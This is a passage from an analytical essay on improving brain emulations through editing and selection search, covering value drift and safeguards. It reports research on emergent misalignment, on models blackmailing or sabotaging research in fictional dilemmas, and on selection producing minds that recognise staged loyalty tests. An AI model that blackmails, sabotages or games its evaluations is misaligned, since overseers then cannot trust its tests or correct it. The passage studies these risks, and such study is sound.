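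Human evidence for either approach is thin. People who score well on working memory also tend to score well on reasoning, but in 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues examined 87 publications on working-memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning or other general abilities. Modafinil had another small effect, 0.28, on people's ability to update the contents of working memory. A real increase in capacity might still work, since practice and drugs leave the underlying circuits as they are. But these results show that better scores on a memory test would not prove that the woman had become more intelligent.

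### Attached software

Attached software, such as a calculator, easily passes Bostrom and Sandberg's test because evolution had no way to give people one. It also needs the least knowledge of the brain. The woman could start with a virtual screen and keyboard, as people do now. With a closer link, a probe would detect from her neurons that she wants to multiply two numbers and pass the numbers to a program. The link would then activate the neurons that normally represent the answer.

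A participant in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that if such links were fast enough, it would make more sense to judge the woman and her software as one system. Chalmers similarly holds that living people's tools can become part of an "extended mind". Judged this way, attached software could raise intelligence enormously, but much of the gain would be in the software. Her own abilities might even decline if she forgot how to check its answers.

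Most tasks would gain little from the closer link at first. Reading a number from a screen takes a second or so, while deciding what to calculate and whether to believe the result may take minutes. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments, run before the recent advances in AI, in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the pairs did considerably better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (by 0.23). The pairs often failed to use the better partner's judgment when it mattered, and a faster connection would not obviously solve that.

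There is some evidence that an adult brain can learn to use a new input. In 2009 researchers used gene therapy to give two adult squirrel monkeys, colour-blind from birth, a light-sensitive pigment they lacked. The monkeys could then tell red from green, apparently using existing circuits. But colour information is much simpler than ideas, and it arrived through an eye whose signals the brain could already process. Connecting a database directly to the woman's thoughts would require translating between its records and her concepts, which differ from anyone else's.

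### Whether small gains would add up

An edit that adds three IQ points is hardly worth making by itself, but an emulation's owners might combine many such edits. Genetic studies suggest that this can work in principle, since ordinary differences in intelligence come partly from hundreds of tiny effects added together, and no living person has all the favourable variants. But the owners couldn't predict the total gain by adding up the effects of each edit. A larger working memory and a higher dopamine level might help with the same tasks for the same reason, or each might upset the balance that the other depends on. The owners would therefore have to test combinations as well as single edits, and just 20 possible edits allow 190 pairs and over a million combinations in all.

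Gains might also build on one another if the woman were a neuroscientist and became better at improving her own brain. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that it could fail. A 10% improvement might lead to another of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, even an endless series of improvements would multiply her original ability by

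1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

so she would never become more than about 21% more able by this route. Greater intelligence might also do little for her skill as a designer. She could think of better experiments, but she would still have to run an edited copy for months to find out whether its memory or judgment slowly got worse.

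## Improving emulations by trial and selection

All of these enhancements start from some idea of what a change will do, but selection can work without one. Farmers raised the milk yield of cows for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was, by breeding from the cows that gave the most milk. Researchers could improve an emulated mind in much the same way, by changing many copies at random or by guesswork, testing them, and building on the best. Such a selection search needs no theory of how the mind works, but needs a reliable way to tell when a mind has improved.

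### Shulman's procedure

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes how to run a search of this kind. Applied to the emulated woman, it would go like this:

1. Researchers save a snapshot of her.
2. They start thousands or millions of copies from it. Each copy gets a different kind of training, or a different change to its software that imitates a drug, brain surgery or a genetic variant.
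3. They test how well each copy performs.
4. They build the next generation from the copies that did best.
5. They delete the rest, which frees the hardware for the next round.

Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Apart from the moral harm of creating damaged people, the search would be too expensive if the failed copies kept occupying computers. The copies would therefore have to accept deletion. Much of Shulman's paper is about why groups of copies who accept it might outcompete everyone else.

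In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code that nobody designed for easy improvement. But she points out that evolution still tries variations on it, and that people could do the same. They could also copy a successful version onto every available computer at once, whereas a useful mutation takes many generations to spread.

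Training experiments look safer than software changes, because a bad textbook rarely damages anyone. Copies would also make very good subjects, because an experiment might need far fewer of them than of living students. To measure a one-point difference between two teaching methods with a standard error of a third of a point, researchers need 18σ² students per method, where σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group. That is 4,050 living students per method if σ is 15, but only 18 identical copies per method if σ is 1. At the early price of $40,000 an hour per copy, though, a hundred-hour course for 36 copies would cost $144 million, so living students would probably be cheaper at first.

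### Whether selection could start an intelligence explosion

Alex Mennen argues that emulations could run an evolutionary algorithm on themselves, selecting for general intelligence, and so set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. The early rounds would rely on trial and error, but a modified emulation might eventually be clever enough to work out how to improve itself directly.

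Mennen recalls that in *The Age of Em*, Hanson is skeptical of improving emulations by trial and selection because random changes tend to harm brains, and people understand brains too poorly to choose better changes. Mennen replies that brains are surprisingly resilient. Some people function well after losing a hemisphere, and electrical stimulation can improve some narrow skills. When the two discussed it, Hanson was apparently not very confident that selection would fail to raise intelligence significantly, but he didn't expect the gains to change emulation society dramatically. In the book, he forecasts an early burst of exploration, followed by a slowly growing range of tweaks that may not add much value.

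Resilience gives Mennen's argument only limited support. Brains might survive many changes, but the same resilience might also mute the effect of improvements, and selection can't do much if all the variants perform alike. Mennen also accepts that the search would be slow from the emulations' point of view, unless someone finds a much faster way to judge a brain than giving it time to attempt difficult tasks.

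### The gain and cost of one generation

Suppose researchers make N variants of the woman and keep only the one with the highest test score. Its expected gain in true ability is

gain = μ + i · r · σ

Here μ is the average effect of a change, which is usually negative, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes' true effects. The test's accuracy, r, is the correlation between test scores and true ability. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations above the average the top score is expected to be.

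Animal and plant breeders use the product i · r · σ to predict progress in one generation, as *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* explains. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* applies it to hens that pile on top of one another, assuming that farmers breed from the best 10%. The intensity in that case is about 1.75. Breeders have to keep many parents to avoid inbreeding, but researchers who can copy a mind need to keep only one. For the best of 10,000 variants the intensity is about 3.85. With an accuracy of 0.7 and a spread of one IQ point,

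i · r · σ = 3.85 × 0.7 × 1 ≈ 2.7 points

The expected gain is 1.7 points if the average change lowers IQ by one point, but if the average change lowers it by three, even the best altered emulation will probably be slightly worse than the original.

An accuracy of 0.7 is harder to reach than it sounds. A single IQ test might take an hour and have an error of about three points, which would swamp a spread of one point and give an accuracy of only 0.32. Eight different tests, each on a fresh copy of the variant, would reduce the error to 3/√8, or 1.06 points, and raise the accuracy to

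r = 1 / √(1² + 1.06²) ≈ 0.69

Each variant therefore needs about eight hours of testing. At $40,000 an hour, testing 10,000 variants costs $3.2 billion, assuming each copy runs at human speed on 20,000 chips. With 2 million chips, researchers could test 100 variants at a time and finish in 33 days. If the copies ran at five times human speed, testing would take about a week and cost $640 million.

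| Variants | Selection intensity | Gain if changes are neutral on average | Gain if they cost one point on average | Cost at $40,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | $3.2 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points | $32 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | $320 million |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points | $3.2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | $320 billion |

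Very large generations are a poor use of money. If changes lower IQ by one point on average, raising the woman's IQ by 30 points would take 18 generations of 10,000 variants and cost $58 billion. With 100 variants per generation, it would take 40 generations but cost only $1.3 billion.

All of this depends on made-up values for μ and σ, since nobody has measured either in a brain. The intensities also assume that the effects follow a bell curve. If large harms are common and large benefits are very rare, the best of 10,000 variants will gain less than the table suggests.

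*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson as expecting engineers to make emulation software several orders of magnitude more efficient at first, before further savings get hard to find. A thousandfold saving would cut the cost of running a generation of 10,000 to $3.2 million. The post itself predicts an explosion by a different route from Mennen's. Emulated engineers would improve the software, which would let more of them run on the same hardware, and the larger group would improve it further. They would not need to become more intelligent, but their work would make selection search much cheaper.

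### Whether useful changes are common

Artificial neural networks are the best place to look for evidence, because researchers can change them at random and see what happens. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of trained language models. In the smallest model, with half a billion weights, none of 500 altered versions matched or beat the original on a set of school arithmetic problems. In a model with 32 billion weights, 64% of the altered versions did. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

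This is encouraging for selection search, since a human brain is much larger and has learned from varied experience. But a version that did better on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialisation increased with size, whereas raising general intelligence requires versions that do better on many tasks at once. Some of the gains were also superficial. Gan and Isola took the 50 best versions of one model and let them vote on each answer. Voting corrected wrong answers to 12.3% of the questions, but on another 19.0% it only fixed the format of answers the original model had already got right.

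In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some words over others, chose the best copies and had them vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights. Much of the improvement therefore came from variety and voting. Fifty slightly different copies of the woman might give better answers as a committee, but none would necessarily be more intelligent than she was.

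How often a random change helps also depends on the ability. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at each of several sizes and checked the 20 best on new questions. For school arithmetic, the search found real improvements in 12 of 18 models. But three of the behaviours it tested did not improve in any model, apparently because only a very narrow range of weights would have produced them. If better reasoning in people requires an equally exact arrangement of synapses, random changes to an emulation will almost never produce it.

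### Whether gains add up

The forty-generation plan assumes that each new gain adds to the earlier ones. Breeding experiments show that this can happen over several generations. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, researchers bred guppies for large or small brains, starting with three groups of 75 pairs and choosing the offspring of the most extreme quarter. Females of the two lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0% after two generations and 10.3% after three. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that the gap had reached 15.4% by the fifth generation, with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons.

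The effect on ability is less certain. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their disputed finding that large-brained females did better on a learning task. The later study found no link between brain size and how the fish learned when the rewarded choice kept switching.

Selective breeding has improved learning in wasps. In an experiment described in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, females learned to associate a colour with the insect pupae in which they lay their eggs. Researchers bred only from wasps that later chose the right colour, and within ten generations all four selected lines had improved. *What are the costs of learning?* reports no loss of lifespan or fertility in these wasps, but the improvement gradually faded once selection stopped. An emulation's gains would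 be easier to preserve, because researchers could always go back to a saved snapshot.

Gains can also build up in language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 random variants in each round, but instead of keeping the best one they combined all of them:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

θ is the list of weights, εₙ is the random change in variant n, Zₙ is how far that variant scored above or below average, and α sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt, so even the failures contribute information. After many rounds, a model with 3 billion weights had gone from 10.0% to 60.5% on the number puzzle, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. Earlier searches of this kind had used 10,000 or more variants per round on much smaller networks. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware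 Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two. The risk with so few is that an all-or-nothing test often gives both the same score, and the round is wasted.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, ran the closest existing equivalent of Shulman's training experiments. Eight copies of a language model practised logic puzzles, each on its own computer with four graphics processors. At intervals, copies that had fallen far behind took on the weights of better ones and continued with randomly altered training settings. Each copy trained for 66 hours, for a total of 2,112 processor-hours. An emulation of a very able person might have less room to improve than these models, which had a lot because they were bad at the puzzles.

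When Xu and colleagues started from badly chosen settings, the selected copies averaged 76.4% on new puzzles, compared with 40.9% for eight copies that trained independently. When they started from settings already tuned by hand, the averages were 77.6% and 75.4%, and the best copy scored about 78% either way. The differences were larger on other tasks, so 78% may be near the limit for these puzzles. Still, selection helped much more from a bad start than from a good one, and emulations would be copied from brains that evolution has already tuned a lot.

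### Whether a short test measures lasting ability

When researchers test many variants, the top scorer's lead is partly luck. If the test had an accuracy of 0.7, the best of 10,000 variants would score about 5.5 points above the average variant but would really be only 2.7 points better. Researchers would have to retest it on new questions to measure its real advantage.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, saw the same effect in a language model. They ranked 200 altered versions of the model by their scores on the 200 questions used to choose between them. Up to a score of about 80%, versions that did better on those questions also did better on new ones. Above that, scores on the original questions rose as high as 88%, but accuracy on new ones stayed at about 68%. Using 1,000 questions instead of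 200 led to better choices.

More questions won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, researchers bred from the fruit flies that did best in a maze meant to test learning. Their descendants climbed differently but learned no better. Selection can also damage something nobody is testing. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* mentions that breeding flies for better learning had made them worse at competing for food.

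The main worry for an emulation is that eight hours of tests would miss a change that slowly damages memory or judgment. Plant breeders have a similar problem, because a variety that does well in trials must also do well on farms, and *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population* adapts the gain equation to deal with it. Suppose the tests measure ability on the day with an accuracy of 0.7, and ability on the day has a correlation of 0.5 with ability a year later. If the errors are unrelated, the tests predict ability a year later with an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The best of 10,000 variants then gains 1.3 points instead of 2.7 before subtracting the average harm. If that harm is one point, the net gain is 0.3 points instead of 1.7.

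Researchers could run the ten best variants for three months before choosing one. At $40,000 an hour for each variant, this would add about $860 million to each generation. Forty generations would then take ten years at human speed, or two years at five times human speed.

### Whether results carry over to other people

Shulman expects some discoveries to depend on quirks of the person in the experiment and others to work on unrelated emulations. Whether a discovery transfers probably depends heavily on the kind of change. A better course in statistics could help many people. Researchers could also apply a change in the strength of one type of receptor to another brain, though it may not help there, just as stimulants affected people differently in the knapsack experiment. A change to particular synapses couldn't carry over, because nobody else's brain has the same synapses.

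Xu and colleagues tested something similar on another set of tasks. They took the training settings that their eight copies had ended up with and used them to train new copies from the beginning. The new copies did better than copies trained with the original settings but worse than the eight that had gone through selection. So part of the gain came from settings that could be reused, and the rest seems to have depended on passing on what successful copies had learned.

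If the woman's improvements don't work on emulations of other people, her owners can still run as many copies of the improved version as they like. Shulman thinks this would favour large groups of copies of one person, since a method that works only on her is worth more when there are a million copies of her.

### How partial understanding would cut the cost

Researchers who knew a little about how the woman's brain works could leave out the changes most likely to harm her. Suppose this raised the average effect of a change from minus one point to zero. The best of 100 variants would then gain 1.8 points for $32 million, slightly more than the best of 10,000 blind variants for $3.2 billion. If they could also pick changes with larger effects, doubling the spread to two points, the same tests would have an accuracy of 0.89 and ten variants would be enough:

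1.54 × 0.89 × 2 ≈ 2.7 points, for $3.2 million

Hanson doubts selection search because he doubts that people would know even this much. But they could start with receptors that existing drugs act on, gene variants linked to test scores, or circuits that seem to hold information in working memory. They could also drop obvious failures early. Giving all 10,000 blind variants a ten-minute test and only the best 500 the full eight-hour test would cost about $230 million instead of $3.2 billion, though the first round would eliminate some good variants.

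Researchers can use the results of earlier trials to predict which changes are worth trying next. Cendra and colleagues did this with a statistical model. In most of their comparisons, 200 trials with this method found a single version that was about as good as or better than the best of 1,000 random ones. On competition mathematics, where few small changes seemed to help, the method mostly found versions that suited the questions used to select them, and the winners did worse than the original model on new questions.

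Partial knowledge might save even more if it replaced the long tests. Tree breeders normally wait about 25 years per generation, partly to see how a tree's offspring grow. *Accuracy of genomic selection for growth and wood quality traits* assumes that predicting growth from the DNA of Norway spruce would cut this to 12.5 years. Breeders would then gain more per year as long as the prediction was more than half as accurate as the normal method. If neuroscientists found patterns of activity in the first day that predicted how well a variant would be learning three months later, they could save most of the $86 million each long test costs.

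AI might also choose the changes. Xu and colleagues tried letting an AI agent decide which copies to keep and what to alter, but their early attempts were fragile and depended heavily on which agent they used and how they worded its instructions.

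## Whether values survive the changes

A selection search keeps whichever copy scores highest on tests of ability, so that copy might reason better than the woman who was scanned but care less about other people. This would be an example of value drift, in which modification or experience unintentionally changes what a mind cares about.

A person's behavior can change without value drift. Suppose the woman gives part of her pay to a charity for homeless people. If she discovers that its director is stealing the money and stops giving, she has learned a fact but still wants to help. If an argument convinces her that her money would do more good in a poorer country, she has changed her mind for a reason. If she stops giving because an edit to her dopamine receptors has made gambling irresistible, her values have drifted.

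If an emulated woman changes her mind after an edit, researchers could check whether an argument persuaded her by showing the same argument to an unedited copy. If the copy changes her mind too, the argument probably caused the change. The check can go wrong because people sometimes fall for bad arguments, and because the edited woman might understand a good argument that her earlier self can't follow.

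Value drift is also different from loss of personal identity. A perfect copy of the woman would have all her values, but some philosophers would still call the copy a different person. Most people's values change between the ages of 20 and 60, but few would say they had become somebody else. People do connect the two when they judge each other, however. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Relatives were most likely to feel the patient was no longer the same person when the patient's moral character had changed. Memory loss mattered much less.

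### The case for starting from a human

Some people think enhancing emulations would be a safer way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI from scratch. An emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to write them down. Its makers could change it in small steps, go back to a snapshot if a step went wrong, and have unmodified copies judge each result. Mennen expects superhuman AI built from scratch to lead either to an excellent outcome or to human extinction, while an enhanced emulation with partly corrupted values might lead to something in between. But he also sees a slightly higher risk of an outcome worse than extinction with emulations, because people are capable of malice.

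Human values are a better start than random ones, but they don't guarantee good behaviour. Many people have treated others terribly once they had power over them, and nobody has ever commanded a million copies of themselves. The 2026 costing of human emulation expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. If an emulation's update rules were slightly wrong, its values could drift before anyone edited it.

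The first emulated people may not be typical. If the scan destroys the brain and often fails, it will mostly attract people who tolerate risk. Anyone who runs a selection search on copies of themselves must also be willing to create many damaged copies. Mennen worries that both conditions favour people who take caution less seriously.

Going back to a snapshot would restore the woman's brain but wouldn't undo what she had done in the meantime, such as moving money, winning over allies or publishing something dangerous. Somebody else would also have to control the snapshots, since the edited woman might prefer to stay as she is. Small steps are safe only if small physical changes make small differences to values.

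### How drugs, stimulation and injury change character

A single dose of a common drug can change how people weigh other people's pain. In a 2015 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues offered healthy volunteers money for accepting electric shocks or for letting a stranger receive them. People gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger after a placebo, about 73 pence after citalopram (an antidepressant that slows the reabsorption of serotonin), and about 35 pence after levodopa (which raises dopamine). Editors could easily imitate either drug in an emulation.

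Longer treatment can alter personality. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues reported on a trial of 240 depressed patients, half of whom took the antidepressant paroxetine. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, fell 6.8 times as much in the paroxetine patients as in placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. The drug therefore changed their personalities more than relief from depression would explain, though most patients would welcome the change.

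The clearest case of unwanted change involves dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine and help people with Parkinson's disease to move. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour. They found at least one of these problems in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. The risk grows over time. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues estimated that about 52% of patients who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. If an edit were tested for only a few hours, the test would miss most changes of this kind.

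Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver steady pulses, can also affect character. In 2006 Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed reports on about 1,400 Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps to control movement. About 4% became manic or mildly manic, and fewer than 0.5% had other recorded personality changes. The second figure may be too low because most of the reports were mainly about movement. However, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that worries about personality change rest heavily on a few cases.

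In one of those cases, which Mariska Mantione and colleagues described in 2014, a Dutch man had electrodes implanted for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but about half a year later he began listening to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. The change was harmless, but neither he nor his doctors had chosen it.

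Frontal injuries do more damage. In a study of Vietnam veterans that Jordan Grafman and colleagues published in 1996, about 14% of those with frontal injuries had got into fights or damaged property, compared with 4% of uninjured veterans. The case of a patient known as EVR is more worrying for anyone who plans to test an emulation. After surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes at 35, he lost his savings in a bad business partnership, could not keep a job and divorced twice. But he still scored well above average on intelligence tests and gave normal answers to questions about moral dilemmas, so researchers relying on those tests would have passed him.

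These studies don't imply that every edit will corrupt an emulation's values. At any one time, more than four in five of Weintraub's patients on agonists had none of the problems he looked for. But large increases in intelligence would probably need bigger changes than any in these studies, and nobody predicted the gambling from what they knew about dopamine and movement.

### How small changes add up under selection

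Selection could turn slight drift into a large change, by the same arithmetic that makes gains in ability add up. Suppose researchers measure how much the woman cares about honesty, in units of the standard deviation among ordinary people. Each random change to her brain shifts this by a typical amount s, and the shifts have a correlation ρ with scores on the ability test. When researchers keep the best scorer, the expected shift is

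drift per generation = i · ρ · s

where i is the selection intensity, 2.51 for the best of 100 variants. Suppose s is 0.1 and ρ is −0.2, perhaps because copies who don't mind cutting corners finish more questions. Honesty then falls by 0.05 units a generation, which nobody would notice. After 40 generations it has fallen by 2 units, enough to take an averagely honest woman down to the bottom 2% of the population.

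If honesty had no connection with test scores, the random shifts would partly cancel out. Over 40 generations they would typically add up to about 0.6 units (0.1 × √40) in either direction. Nobody has measured s or ρ for any human value, but the choice of test matters because a test that rewards a bad trait even slightly will do more harm over many generations than much larger random errors.

### What language models show about training

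Editors might also change an emulation through training, and the evidence about the effects of training comes from AI. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The models began to recommend crimes and praise dictators in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time to one set of questions and 6% to another, while the original model almost never did. When the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

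Perhaps the training changes which character the model plays. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad training data from four unrelated fields pushed models along the same few directions of internal activity, which existed before the training. Blocking those directions during training prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. The measured amount of misalignment depends on who or what grades the answers. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while wrong advice produces models that give harmful recommendations.

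According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), teaching a model one narrow political or social stance can give it a whole ideology that its developers didn't intend, even if the training data looks harmless.

Retraining can also hide the problem. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model did much better on the standard tests but still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code training.

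Good character can spread from narrow training too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. In the best training set, the model gave thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas and faced none itself. This set worked as well as a set of direct examples 28 times its size. It also improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit, where direct training had helped much less.

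A model's earlier training affects what it learns from the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two models had identical final training but adopted different values, because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. But Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

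Brains may not respond the same way. A language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, so a little training may be enough to switch it from one character to another. An adult has one fairly settled character, and writing careless code doesn't usually lead a programmer to admire dictators. Ordinary learning in a brain also works differently from gradient descent, which may also help protect that character. An editor who used gradient descent on an emulation would lose that protection and could change the emulated brain in ways that normal experience never would.

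The lessons about testing carry over better, because they don't depend on how a mind learns. If researchers train an emulation on a test, they can no longer infer much from a good result about how she behaves elsewhere. They should also look for trouble in situations that resemble the edit, as in the insecure code case. If they find a fault, restoring an earlier snapshot would be safer than training it away.

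### Safeguards and how they fail

Mennen suggests leaving a long time between generations so that the improved minds can work out how to reduce value drift in the next one. He also suggests stopping once they are somewhat cleverer than people and having them design safe AI instead. But waiting doesn't reduce drift unless the improved minds want to protect the original values. An emulated woman who had already become less honest might use the time to protect her new values. Rivals who didn't wait would get ahead, which is why Mennen favours strict regulation or a monopoly. Shulman warns that competition could force emulations to adopt productive changes that risk insanity or altered values.

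Shulman would test loyalty by putting copies in staged situations and watching both their behaviour and their brain activity. Researchers could offer a thousand copies the same bribe, and none would remember an earlier test. Rare failures would still escape them. If 800 copies all refuse the bribe, the highest failure rate p that fits the result with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.4%

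If her owners then ran a million copies, nearly 4,000 might accept a similar bribe.

The woman would also know that she was an emulation and that her owners might be testing her. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that deals with this by repeatedly tricking an emulation called Emma into believing that she has escaped into the real world. The company then erases her memory and adjusts her brain if she misuses her freedom. Over many rounds, this could select for an Emma who recognises staged escapes instead of one with better values.

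Having earlier snapshots review the changes avoids some of these problems, because the reviewer has the values that everyone is trying to protect, but the choice of snapshot matters a lot. If honesty falls by 0.05 units a generation and reviewers notice only differences of 0.2 units or more, a reviewer who compares each version with the previous one will approve all 40 generations, whereas the original woman would notice the decline after four.

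The original has a different weakness, since she may not understand her successor. Suppose the new version, after 40 generations, wants to break a promise and gives an argument that the original can't follow. The original loses much of the benefit of greater intelligence if she rejects everything she can't follow, but she is no longer reviewing the changes if she accepts such arguments on trust. A recent version would understand the argument better but might share its faults. The owners could ask two successors to argue opposite sides in front of the original. This would help if one of them could point out a specific mistake, but much less if both had drifted in the same way and neither wanted to mention it.

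Doctors have already had to decide which version of a patient should choose his treatment. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was rational but bedridden. The doctors switched the stimulation off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could trust his unstimulated judgment only because he still understood both conditions. An unenhanced person would not understand their enhanced successor's condition nearly as well.

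Asking for consent before each step fails in a subtler way, because after the first edit, the woman who agrees is a version that somebody has already changed. If an edit happened to make her more willing to accept edits, later requests for consent would not reveal the problem. She could guard against this by giving the original snapshot a permanent veto, much as some people with bipolar disorder sign instructions while well about how others should treat them when ill. But the original would still need to understand what she was vetoing.

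### The cost to the copies

The experiments might harm people, since nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The bioethics site BioEdge reports that he advises assuming an emulation may have any mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. By that standard, running a copy with a damaged frontal lobe is like damaging a person's frontal lobe.

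Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable at present to put the chance that Emma has interests like a human being's below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would mean the company's treatment of her needs a justification. They list ten ways the company wrongs her, including creating her for its own purposes, making her suffer, deceiving her, manipulating her beliefs, watching her thoughts and destroying her copies. Several of these are also safety measures, so protecting other people from a dangerous emulation conflicts with treating her well. For example, a test works better if she doesn't recognise it as one.

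Bradley and Saad dispute that the company would be destroying copies in self-defence, because most of those copies are no immediate threat and the company created the danger itself. Giving one copy pleasant experiences wouldn't compensate another for its suffering. The company could watch for brain states that mean pain in people and prevent them, but this would be difficult with heavily altered brains, because nobody would know what their states felt like. Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible, but they want companies to solve these problems before going ahead.

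Deleting a copy might matter less than it seems. If the woman's owners run a copy for an hour and delete it, another copy from the same snapshot can carry on, having lost only that hour. Shulman, following Hanson, says that some people would see this as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. This view fits the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that what matters in survival is that memories and character continue, whichever body or machine carries them. Shulman would also use deletion as a safeguard, since a copy that runs only briefly has little time for its values to drift.

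Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is normally bad partly because it ends a person's experience for ever, but an emulation restored from a backup would lose only the memories made since the backup. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of his paper, lists deleting one copy while others keep running as one of the open questions.

Philosophers are divided on a similar case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In the 2009 survey that Shulman cites, slightly more thought the traveller survives than dies. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% death. Shulman acknowledges that the question is about a person's successor, and that someone might accept a successor as herself but not a copy running alongside her.

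The forgotten-night view is also most convincing for short experiments on unaltered copies. With 100 variants per generation and eight one-hour tests for each, 40 generations would use 32,000 copies, and each would lose about an hour. But giving ten variants in every generation a three-month trial, to catch slow changes like the gambling, would total 100 years of experience, and each deleted copy would lose three months of memories, friendships and plans. An altered copy might also have come to care about things that no surviving version cares about.

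A company that saved the copies instead of deleting them could restart them later. Bradley and Saad object that the company would need a rule for when to save a copy and a guarantee that nobody would later destroy the backups. Saving every state would also encourage the company to create people it never intended to run again.

The woman could consent before her scan, and each copy would remember agreeing. Emma couldn't consent, because she began as an average of thousands of scanned brains and at first had no coherent wishes. But a volunteer who wakes up as the copy with the frightening side effects may regret agreeing, and medical researchers normally let volunteers withdraw at any time. For a copy, withdrawing might mean asking to keep running, which would be very expensive. A badly damaged copy might not be able to ask for anything, so the woman and her owners would have to agree beforehand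 on when to stop an experiment, and give somebody independent the power to stop it.

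## Copying able minds compared with improving them

The woman's owners could avoid most of these experiments by leaving her mind unchanged and running more copies of it, which requires no further understanding of the brain. Improving her is worthwhile only if it adds something that more copies of her, or of someone more able, would not.

### What copying gives

A company that wants a thousand excellent programmers today has to find a thousand people, and most of them won't be as good as the best. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), an essay on *The Age of Em*, points out that a company using emulations could find one very good, hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times.

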